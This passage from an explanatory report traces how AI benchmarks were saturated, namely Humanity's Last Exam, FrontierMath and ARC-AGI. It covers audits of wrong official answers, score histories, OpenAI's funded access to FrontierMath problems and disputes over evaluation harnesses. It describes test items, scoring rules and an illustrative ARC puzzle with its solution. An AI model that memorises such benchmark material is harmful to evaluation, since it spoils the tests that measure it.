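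A model with a calibration error of zero may still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it gets 46% of questions right and states 46% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The measure also has flaws that make models look worse calibrated than they are. The marking model records 100% confidence when an answer doesn't state any, and a model that is confident and correct counts as overconfident when the official answer is wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the questions or official answers, so some of the measured miscalibration probably comes from errors in the exam.

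### How many official answers are wrong?

FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for scientific research, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the researchers checked the 321 text-only questions in these subjects with independent experts and Crow, an AI agent that searches scientific papers. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

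An official answer can conflict with the literature and still be right. The organisers deliberately accepted questions based on contributors' own experiments, which published papers may not cover. Sometimes only one reviewer knew of a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper.

The organisers, Phan and colleagues, repeated part of the audit on a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. They used several reviewers for each question and let its author reply to objections. They found a disagreement rate of about 18%. If a single dissenting reviewer counts against a question, the rate rises to 25%, which is close to FutureHouse's result. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts have to object before an answer counts as doubtful.

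The organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam, based on a sample of 200 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Before drawing this sample, they had used an earlier audit to remove or revise questions of the types that most often caused problems, such as those with rounded numbers as answers.

The way the organisers selected questions helps to explain these rates. The automatic check kept questions that models appeared to get wrong. If the official answer was wrong, a model that answered correctly appeared to have failed, so nearly all such questions passed, while most sound ones didn't. If, for illustration, 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and all 2,100 of them passed, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that got through. Human reviewers could have removed them, but not reliably in five minutes.

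Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the official answer and the worked solution separately, while several AI models made eight attempts at each question. In-house experts then accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed corrections to questions with repairable flaws, and the in-house experts settled on a final version of each, yielding another 1,143 usable questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain.

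The 73% includes questions that may not be wrong, because the experts accepted a question unchanged only if they saw no serious ambiguity, and the uncertain group includes questions outside their expertise. The effect on scores is more informative. Eight leading models gained 7 to 10 points on average on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points on the items where the original question or answer was faulty. If those items account for the whole gain, they make up between 18% (7/40) and 33% (10/30) of the exam, in line with the other audits.

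The gain may be inflated because the checkers saw the models' answers, and their corrections may lean towards those answers. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, and the Qwen team took part in the work. However, human experts made the final decision on every correction.

Because of these errors, the top score may understate the leading model's accuracy. If 15.4% of the official answers are wrong and the model never matches a wrong one, its 54.8% score means it answered 65% of the sound questions correctly (54.8/84.6). If 30% are wrong, that figure rises to 78%. There is no comparably firm figure for humans. Live Science reports about 90% for experts in their own fields, which is hard to reconcile with audits in which experts rejected about one in six official answers.

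### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

The organisers first described the exam as the final academic benchmark of its kind. When the paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), they called it "expert-level" instead. By then they had also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting.

The Center for AI Safety released the current edition of HLE-Rolling on 17 September 2026, after a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. Phan and colleagues also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. They want researchers to have a replacement ready when models reach the original exam's "noise ceiling", where faulty questions prevent further gains. Correcting wrong answers should raise scores and replacing easy questions should lower them, so a score on HLE-Rolling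 can't extend the series from the original exam and should be reported with the date of the edition.

HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that the organisers call a refined subset of the exam, followed on 22 September. The highest scores reported by mid-November are 80.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 72.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 71.3% for Gemini 4 Neon. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2 points, so Fable 5.2's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the gap between Astra and Neon could be.

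Unlike GPQA, the new set still separates the models well. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is fourth with 44.9%, more than 26 points behind Gemini 4 Neon. The lowest of the 14 listed models, an Nvidia model, scores 8.8%.

The difference between 54.8% on the full exam and 80.2% on HLE-Diamond does not measure progress, because the questions are different. Dropping faulty questions would raise every strong model's score even if the model stayed the same. Testing one model on both sets with the same settings would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of questions.

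### Why has the exam lasted?

Almost two years after the exam's release, the top score on the full set is still only about 55% without tools, partly because some questions require obscure knowledge. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact that a model never learned, such as the meaning of an inscription in ancient Palmyrene, another of the exam's subjects. The launch results fit this explanation, since o3-mini scored far above o1 in mathematics but below it in the humanities. So does the early success of deep research, which could look things up. But mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, so missing facts are unlikely to be the main obstacle.

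Wrong official answers can account for a larger share of a model's misses as its score rises. In early 2025, o1 missed 92% of the questions, and even if 30% of the official answers were wrong, they would account for only about a third of those misses. The leader misses 45%. If 15% to 30% of the official answers are wrong and the leader misses all of those questions, they account for between a third and two-thirds of its misses.

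The rest is real difficulty, which the organisers increased by removing most of the questions that 2024 models could answer. GPQA did not do this. The breadth of Humanity's Last Exam also slows progress. Chemistry accounts for 7% of the questions and engineering for 4%, so a model that mastered either subject would gain only a few points.

Difficulty was probably the main obstacle through 2025, but faulty answers in the exam have since become a serious obstacle too. Testing today's leading models on the 668 questions that Zhai and colleagues accepted unchanged would help show which matters more now. If the models score around 90%, the original exam is close to exhausted and most of the remaining misses come from its own errors. A score around 60% would mean that the questions are still hard.

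## How fast did research mathematics problems fall?

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, no model could solve 2% of the problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of the main set in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part, Tier 4, in September. Between those two results, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems and released a corrected version. The correction probably explains more of the late rise on Tier 4 than improvements in the models do.

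### What a FrontierMath problem looks like

FrontierMath problems are original, and each has an exact answer that is almost impossible to guess. One of the twelve public problems, as first printed, had the answer 281,718,171,540.

FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, announced in 2024, range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Tier 4, added in July 2025, is research-level mathematics. Most FrontierMath problems take specialists hours or days, but Tier 4 problems can take weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on tests in October 2025.

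Epoch AI also held a competition in which eight teams of people worked on FrontierMath problems. The teams scored about 35% if a problem counts as solved when any team solved it. That is generous because it gives people several attempts at each problem. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* puts the fairer figure at about 20–30%. This is only a rough human baseline, because the competition had a different mix of difficulty from the full benchmark. It is also weak evidence of what a specialist could do with several days and a problem from their own field.

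### How Epoch AI grades a run

The model receives one problem at a time and can write and run Python code while it works. It then submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A program runs the function for up to 30 seconds and checks the result. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. The model is also asked to explain its reasoning, but the explanation doesn't affect the score, so it can get full credit for a correct answer it hasn't proved.

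Each attempt has a limit of one million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A model that reaches 660,000 has to submit an answer in its next message. Until 13 November 2025, the limit was a tenth as large. Epoch AI raised it because models were increasingly running out of tokens, then re-ran a selection of recent, high-performing models. Part of the progress around that date may therefore come from the higher limit.

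Some of the strongest systems were at first available only through their developers' websites, so Epoch AI entered the problems by hand and graded the answers itself. These systems could also search the web, which Epoch AI allows because the problems are private and mathematicians look up papers too. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved a Tier 4 problem that every earlier model had failed, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

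### Why o3 has two scores

In December 2024, about a month after the announcement, OpenAI presented a new reasoning model, o3. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that every available model scored below 2% and that o3 had reached over 25% in internal tests with "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April, with o3 scoring around 10%.

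Epoch AI offers several possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or let the model compute for longer. It also tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

The difference in problem sets can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180 problems, o3 would have scored only 16% on those. This assumes the larger set contains nearly all of the smaller one, which is likely but not certain.

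The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, had tested o3 in December, and its *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI confirmed the public version was different. Both scores may therefore be accurate for what each organisation tested. The 10% score is the better starting point for a history of the benchmark because it describes a model people could use and comes from the organisation that produced most of the later scores.

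### The record in dated steps

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best model at launch | Under 2% | – | Original |
| April 2025 | o3 | About 10% | – | Original |
| July 2025 | o4-mini (high effort) | – | 6% | Original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | Original |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | Original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% | Original |
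| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% | Corrected |

On FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, the top score took about 16 months to rise from under 2% to 50%. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% three months later, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, but the problems had changed in between. The Tiers 1–3 column ends in June because OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra covers only Tier 4.

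Single scores also understate how many problems were within reach of the models, because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, published in October 2025, reports the results of running GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times at medium effort. The share of problems solved at least once grew more and more slowly and seemed likely to level off below 50%. Counting every run of every model raised the share to 57%. Epoch AI guessed that the share would stay below 70% even if all these models were run endlessly. The errors discovered in 2026 are another possible explanation for that limit.

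### Tier 4 before the correction

Tier 4 originally had 50 problems, two of which Epoch AI made public. Scores are based on the other 48, so each problem is worth about two percentage points. On launch day, the best model was o4-mini, which solved three problems (6.25%), according to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* on the forecasting site Manifold.

With so few problems, a small lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another. GPT-5 Pro set its record of 13% by solving six problems, one more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro twice, and it solved six problems each time, but only four were the same in both runs.

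Technical faults could also lower a model's score by several points. Epoch AI had trouble connecting to Gemini 3 Pro after its release and marked three Tier 4 problems as wrong because the model never completed them. If it had solved all three, its score would have been 25% instead of 19%. For xAI's Grok 4, which scored 2% in July 2025, such errors affected eight of the 48 problems.

The rise in early 2026 was too large to be noise. *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, published in The Decoder, reports that the model solved 15 problems, including four that no model had solved before. Mathematicians who looked at the solutions were mostly positive, though some found certain explanations imprecise.

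GPT-5.4 Pro then solved 18, or 38%. The standard error of a score at this level is about 7 points, so the improvement on GPT-5.2 Pro could be due to chance. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* also describes ten runs of the ordinary version of GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting. Together, these runs solved 38% of the problems, the same share as the Pro version's single run. One of the ten runs solved a problem that no model had solved before. By then, models had solved 20 of the 48 problems at least once, up from nine in October.

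Google's AI co-mathematician, a system that coordinates AI agents on research tasks, scored 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% without that system, according to the online wiki AgentWiki, which cites a newsletter. Both scores almost certainly come from the original set, because they match whole numbers of problems out of 48 (23 and 9) but not out of the 41 private problems that remained after the correction. The system therefore solved three more problems than all models together had solved by March.

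A 29-point gap between a model and a system of agents shows how much a score can depend on the harness. The gap can't be attributed to better organisation alone, because a group of agents also tends to use far more computation than a single attempt. For the same reason, the 48% doesn't belong in the same series as results from Epoch AI's standard set-up.

### The last problems in Tier 4

Anthropic's models improved especially fast. Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. In June, Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on the corrected problems at maximum reasoning effort, while GPT-5.5 was at about 75%, according to The Decoder's report on Epoch AI's tests.

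In September, OpenAI published scores of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.8% for both Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. Astra's score is consistent with 40 correct answers out of the 41 private problems. OpenAI cannot see some of these problems, so Epoch AI presumably ran or graded the test.

Astra leads Fable 5.1 by four problems, about 1.7 times the standard error of the difference, which is too little to be convincing on its own. Epoch AI's *AI in math* also ranks Astra first on a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, which makes the ranking more credible. Tier 4 can no longer show whether a later model is better, because only one problem is left to gain. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI calls this the "end of one era, start of another". Epoch AI had already announced FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of problems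 that mathematicians have not solved.

### Who paid for the problems?

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, but most readers and many of the contributing mathematicians didn't know this at first. The benchmark's paper did not mention OpenAI until its fifth version, which included an acknowledgment of the company's support and appeared on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3's score.

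*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the complaint public in January 2025. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to discuss the problems by email, so that no AI company would obtain them. Many readers had assumed that the questions and answers were fully private. The post's author argued that the mathematicians should have known who was paying before deciding to take part.

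One worry in the discussion that followed was that OpenAI might train on the problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. One contributor answered that even a written promise would offer little reassurance, because nobody outside the company could check whether OpenAI had kept it.

Several commenters worried more about repeated testing than about training on the problems. Unlike competitors without the problems, a company that can run the test whenever it likes can try many small changes to a model and keep those that raise the score. Over time this could favour models that are good at FrontierMath in particular.

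Besiroglu admitted that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, which Epoch AI requested before the November announcement and received shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but it told only some of them. Epoch AI may publish results for any company's models, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with other companies.

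The arrangement also weakened OpenAI's first claim. When OpenAI tested o3 in December 2024, Epoch AI had not finished a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the result accurately. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch AI could not vouch for the result until it had tested the model on a held-out set, which it was still developing.

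### Did access to the problems help OpenAI?

OpenAI's access differs between the tiers. It has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In the original Tier 4 it had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 entirely to itself. If access had raised OpenAI's scores, its models should do better on the problems whose solutions it has. Epoch AI made this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro:

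| | OpenAI has the solutions | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

The Tier 4 result is the opposite of what memorisation would produce. The model solved 11 of the 20 problems that OpenAI had never seen and seven of the 28 that it had. If both groups were equally hard, a gap at least this unusual would occur by chance about 7% of the time, just short of the usual 5% threshold for significance. GPT-5 Pro had shown the same pattern. Five of the eight problems it solved in at least one of its two runs were ones OpenAI had not seen.

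On Tiers 1–3 the gap is 10 points in the opposite direction. Its standard error is nearly 8 points, so Epoch AI rightly calls it not significant. But the comparison is so imprecise that a real advantage of 10 or even 20 points could go undetected. Readers who distrust the higher figure can use the 42% score on the held-out problems, which is still more than 20 times the launch score.

Both comparisons would be misleading if the held-out problems were easier or harder than the rest. Testing another company's model on the same two groups would reveal a difference in difficulty, because no other company has access to either group.

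Scores from other developers are better evidence that the progress was real. Anthropic has no access to the private problems, yet Claude Fable 5 scored higher than GPT-5.5. Astra's result also leaves little doubt that the progress on Tier 4 was real. Epoch AI removed seven problems in the correction, so at least 13 of the original 20 held-out problems remain. Astra missed only one problem, so it solved at least 12 of the held-out ones.

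### Errors in 42% of the problems

In 2024, Epoch AI's second review of a sample had suggested errors in about one in 20 problems. The true rate was about eight times as high. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that a review with the help of AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, it released version 2 on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes:

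| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Some faults had been found earlier. The public problem with the twelve-digit answer had a mistake in its question, and several models had correctly answered the question as printed. In January 2026, Epoch AI repaired two Tier 4 problems, one with a faulty grading program and one with a faulty statement. GPT-5.2 Pro got both right once they were fixed.

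Those cases suggest why the errors stayed hidden for so long. When models solved less than 2% of the problems, a problem with a wrong official answer looked like a hard one. Once models could solve many of the problems, a confident answer that disagreed with the official one became a reason to recheck the problem. Reviewers who start from a model's objection may be too ready to accept it. However, human reviewers checked the changes, and Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a summary on a vendor's blog, notes that the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same while all their scores rose.

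### How much of the late rise came from the correction?

The clearest evidence comes from GPT-5.5, which Digital Applied lists at about 35% on the original Tier 4 and 72.5% on the corrected version. The second score is close to the 75% that The Decoder reported.

The numbers of corrected and removed problems show whether such a large jump is plausible. A score of 35% on the original set means 17 of 48 problems. The correction would have helped GPT-5.5 most if it had solved none of the faulty problems before and all of the repaired ones afterwards:

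- original set: 17/48 = 35%
- after the removal of seven unsolved problems: 17/41 = 41%
- with all twelve repaired problems solved as well: (17 + 12)/41 = 71%

The reported 72.5% is slightly above this maximum, so the correction could account for nearly the whole jump, but only if almost every repaired problem went from unsolved to solved. A higher effort setting or a lucky second run may have contributed a few points.

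Scores rose about 62 points, from GPT-5.5's original 35% to GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%. Astra scored 25 points more than GPT-5.5 on the same corrected problems, so about 40% of the rise came from better models. The remaining 37 points or so, about 60%, came with the change of problems.

The split is similar if the calculation counts the improvement in models first. If every error made the official answer impossible to match, the maximum score on the original Tier 4 was 29 of 48 problems, or 60%. Better models could then have added about 25 points to GPT-5.5's score, and the rest could only have come from correcting the errors. If some of the errors were harmless, the maximum was higher and better models account for more of the gain.

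Tiers 1–3 have no such pair of scores, so it is less certain how much of the gain came from the correction. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the original set and Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected one, a difference of 37 points. If fatal errors made a third of the original problems unsolvable, the highest possible score was 67%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved 75% of the sound problems (50/67). On that estimate, the correction accounts for about 25 of the 37 points.

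If all the errors were fatal, the maximum score was only 57%, and the correction could explain the entire rise. That is unlikely, because models had solved 57% of the problems at least once by October 2025. They would have to have solved every sound problem by then, when GPT-5 seemed unable to reach 50% even with repeated attempts. A ceiling of about 67% also fits Epoch AI's guess that the models of that time would level off below 70%, so errors in the test may partly explain why the models seemed to be nearing a limit.

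The errors also affect when models passed the halfway mark. No model in Epoch AI's standard set-up had reached 50% on the original Tier 4 by March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 problems. If none of those 18 was among the seven Epoch AI later removed, the model would have needed to solve only three of the twelve repaired problems to pass 50% on the corrected set (21/41). It probably could have, which would put the halfway mark about eight months after Tier 4's launch instead of eleven.

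## How fast did abstraction puzzles fall?

For five years after François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, no AI system came near the scores of people who had tried them. OpenAI's o3-preview reached 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with far more computation. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and the top score rose from 3% to over 90% in about 16 months. ARC-AGI-3 came out a year later, and the top score rose from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months. GPT-6 Astra got that 62.7%. It also got 99.9% on the same day with different software around it, and people disagree about which figure to use.

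### A puzzle in the ARC format

An ARC task has a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, and at least one new grid to complete. The example below is much simpler than a real task. Letters stand for red, blue, green and yellow cells, and dots for black ones.

```
Pair 1      Pair 2      Pair 3      New grid

. R .       B . .       Y . .       R . G
. . .       . . G       B . .       . . .
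. . .       . . .       . . .       B . .

  ↓           ↓           ↓           ↓

. . .       . . .       . . .       ? ? ?
. . .       . . .       Y . .       ? ? ?
. R .       B . G       B . .       ? ? ?
```

The coloured cells seem to fall to the bottom of the grid. In pair 1, a red cell moves from the top row to the bottom, which could also result from flipping the grid upside down or moving every cell down two rows. Pair 2 rules out both alternatives, because flipping would leave the green cell in the middle row and moving it down two rows would push it off the grid. Pair 3 shows that a falling cell stops when it lands on another. In the new grid, the red cell therefore drops one row and rests on the blue one, and the green cell drops to the bottom right corner.

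Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten colours. The solver has two attempts at each new grid and must get every cell right. People see coloured squares, while a language model usually receives rows of digits, one for each colour.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns something new, and he wanted to measure that rather than how much it already knows. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that a solver needs only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which includes objects, simple counting and the difference between inside and outside. Children usually have it before age four, so adults can start on a puzzle without any training.

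Two people tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task. The sample is tiny, and ARC-AGI-2 results suggest that an average member of the public might do noticeably worse.

### ARC-AGI-1, from 2019 to 2026

Chollet held the first contest in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. It drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winning program tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the example pairs. The best contest score in 2023 was 30%, according to ARC Prize. In 2024, the top score rose to 53.5% with the help of test-time training, in which a neural network adjusts its internal values to fit each puzzle's examples before it answers.

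General-purpose language models did much worse. GPT-4o solved only about 5% of the tasks in 2024.

The jump came on 20 December 2024, when ARC Prize announced the results of o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3. It scored 75.7% at a setting that cost about $200 per task and 87.5% at one that cost over $1,000 per task, according to the forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). A person takes about 30 seconds per task on average. The higher score passed the 85% required for the contest's grand prize, but the contest is for open-source systems that run on a small computing budget. Customers never had access to this version of o3, or to the one that produced its first FrontierMath score.

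The price per task then fell even faster than the scores rose. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched the lower o3-preview score for $0.49 a task, about 1/400 of what o3-preview had cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in February 2026 at $0.52 a task, according to Zvi Mowshowitz.

ARC-AGI-1 can no longer rank the best models. In ARC Prize's *Results* for October and November 2026, five models from three developers all scored exactly 98.5%. The tie suggests that all five fail the same one or two tasks, perhaps because those tasks are ambiguous or have an error in the answer key.

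A high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require a general-purpose model either. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant, describes a model with 75 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Large language models can have a thousand times as many or more. Cognizant trained the model only on ARC material, and it solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks, which are a weaker test than the ones o3-preview faced. Training and testing together took just over four hours on one graphics processor. On ARC-AGI-2, the same model solved only about 17%.

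### ARC-AGI-2 and its human baselines

ARC-AGI-2 has the same grid format as ARC-AGI-1 but more complex rules. A task may require several steps in the right order, or contain shapes whose meaning the solver has to work out. People take about 300 seconds per task on average, ten times as long as on the earlier benchmark.

More than 400 people without special training tested the new tasks, and the average tester solved 60%. ARC Prize also says that humans can solve 100%, meaning that at least two people solved each task, out of the two to ten who tried it. Like the experts' perfect score on GPQA Diamond, the 100% is partly a result of selection, because ARC Prize chose the tasks after testing. The 60% is the better baseline for a single model.

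At first, models were far from either figure, with OpenAI's o3 scoring 3.0%. The 2025 Kaggle contest, which ended in November, had 1,455 teams. The winning team, from Nvidia, scored 24% at $0.20 a task, using test-time training and large numbers of artificial puzzles.

Commercial models overtook the contest winners that month. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, and with extra software from the company Poetiq it reached 54%, close to the average human tester's score. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The record was 92.5% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 raised it to 95.8% in November.

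Contest entries are tested on a fully private set of 120 tasks. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a separate "semi-private" set of 120, because the tasks have to pass through the developers' own servers, where they could leak. With 120 tasks, the standard error of a score near 95% is about 2 points, so GPT-6.2's lead over Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 94.2%, could easily be due to chance.

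### How a refinement loop works

Poetiq's software is an example of a refinement loop, which Chollet and colleagues consider the main theme of progress on ARC in 2025. In a refinement loop, a system proposes a solution, tests it and uses the errors to improve it. For the puzzle with the falling cells, it could go like this:

1. The model studies the pairs and writes a short program that flips the grid upside down.
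2. The software runs this program on the first grid of each pair and compares the result with the second. Flipping works for pair 1 and fails for pairs 2 and 3.
3. The software sends the errors back to the model.
4. The model writes a new program that moves every coloured cell to the bottom row. Pairs 1 and 2 now come out right, but in pair 3 two cells end up in the same place.
5. The model adds the rule that a cell stops when it lands on another. All three pairs come out right, so the software runs the program on the new grid and submits the result.

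The loop works because the example pairs come with answers, so the software can check a program without the solution to the new grid. A wrong program can still pass this check by accident. If pair 3 were missing, the program from step 4 would pass but fail on the new grid, where the red and blue cells share a column.

Versions of the method differ in what they revise. Jeremy Berman's system writes its rules in plain English and develops many candidates in parallel, while Eric Pang's writes Python programs and saves useful pieces for later puzzles. Chollet and colleagues also count test-time training, which revises the network itself, as a refinement loop.

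Reasoning models do something similar in their chains of thought, proposing a rule and trying another if it fails on one of the pairs. The length of these chains varies enormously. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task using 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points, but the extra attempts raised the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Such a loop also needs a fairly capable model, because it can't select a good program that the model never writes.

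### ARC-AGI-3 and its games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player has to work out what the keys do and how to win by experimenting, then use what it has learned on later levels, which combine the same ideas in harder ways.

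The foundation set up its own studio to build the games. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Most of the games take people only a few minutes. The designers also checked that luck wouldn't be enough to win, and a program that pressed random keys for a million steps was not supposed to get past any level except the first, which serves as a tutorial.

To check that the games differed, the designers looked at the programs needed to solve them. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. The designers had also tried to make the tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 2 distinct from one another and from anything on the web.

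The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. For each level, the calculation is:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 100%

The score is the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions. If people need 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model gets 25%, and if it needs 100, it gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight, and a model that uses fewer actions than people gets no bonus. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the squaring is meant to penalize models that try everything until something works.

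The choice of human baseline therefore greatly affects scores. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's September account uses the median player among those who finished the level, an easier standard. Under either rule, a typical person scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48%. Someone who finished every level with 44% more actions than the baseline would get that score. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but the scoring formula makes 48% plausible.

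### From under 1% to 62.7%

The best models scored almost nothing at launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. The foundation's revised paper in April put Opus 4.6 in the lead with 0.50%.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | 20% | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| 2024 | Best contest entry | 53.5% | – | – |
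| December 2024 | o3-preview | 75.7%; 87.5% | – | – |
| 2025 | o3 | – | 3.0% | – |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 31% | – |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 77.1% | 0.37% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | – | 62.7%; 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that scores on the older puzzles were a poor predictor of performance on the games. It solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-1 and more than three-quarters of ARC-AGI-2 but could hardly play the games.

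Models made little progress in spring. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6* by the newsletter writer Alberto. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model scored 30.16%, almost four times the previous record.

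The squared formula exaggerates some of these jumps. A model that finishes every level scores 11% if it takes three times as many actions as a human, and 25% if it takes twice as many. But the early models scored below 1%, so they must have failed to finish most levels.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

The dispute about harnesses began with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8%. The score surprised OpenAI because the model could beat commercial video games, so the company examined the logs. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, though the model could still see its earlier moves and brief notes about them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

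OpenAI reran the public games using two features of its API. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways and published the results on 3 September. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the developer offers, which for Astra are the two that OpenAI had used for Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score for each level of reasoning effort:

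| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
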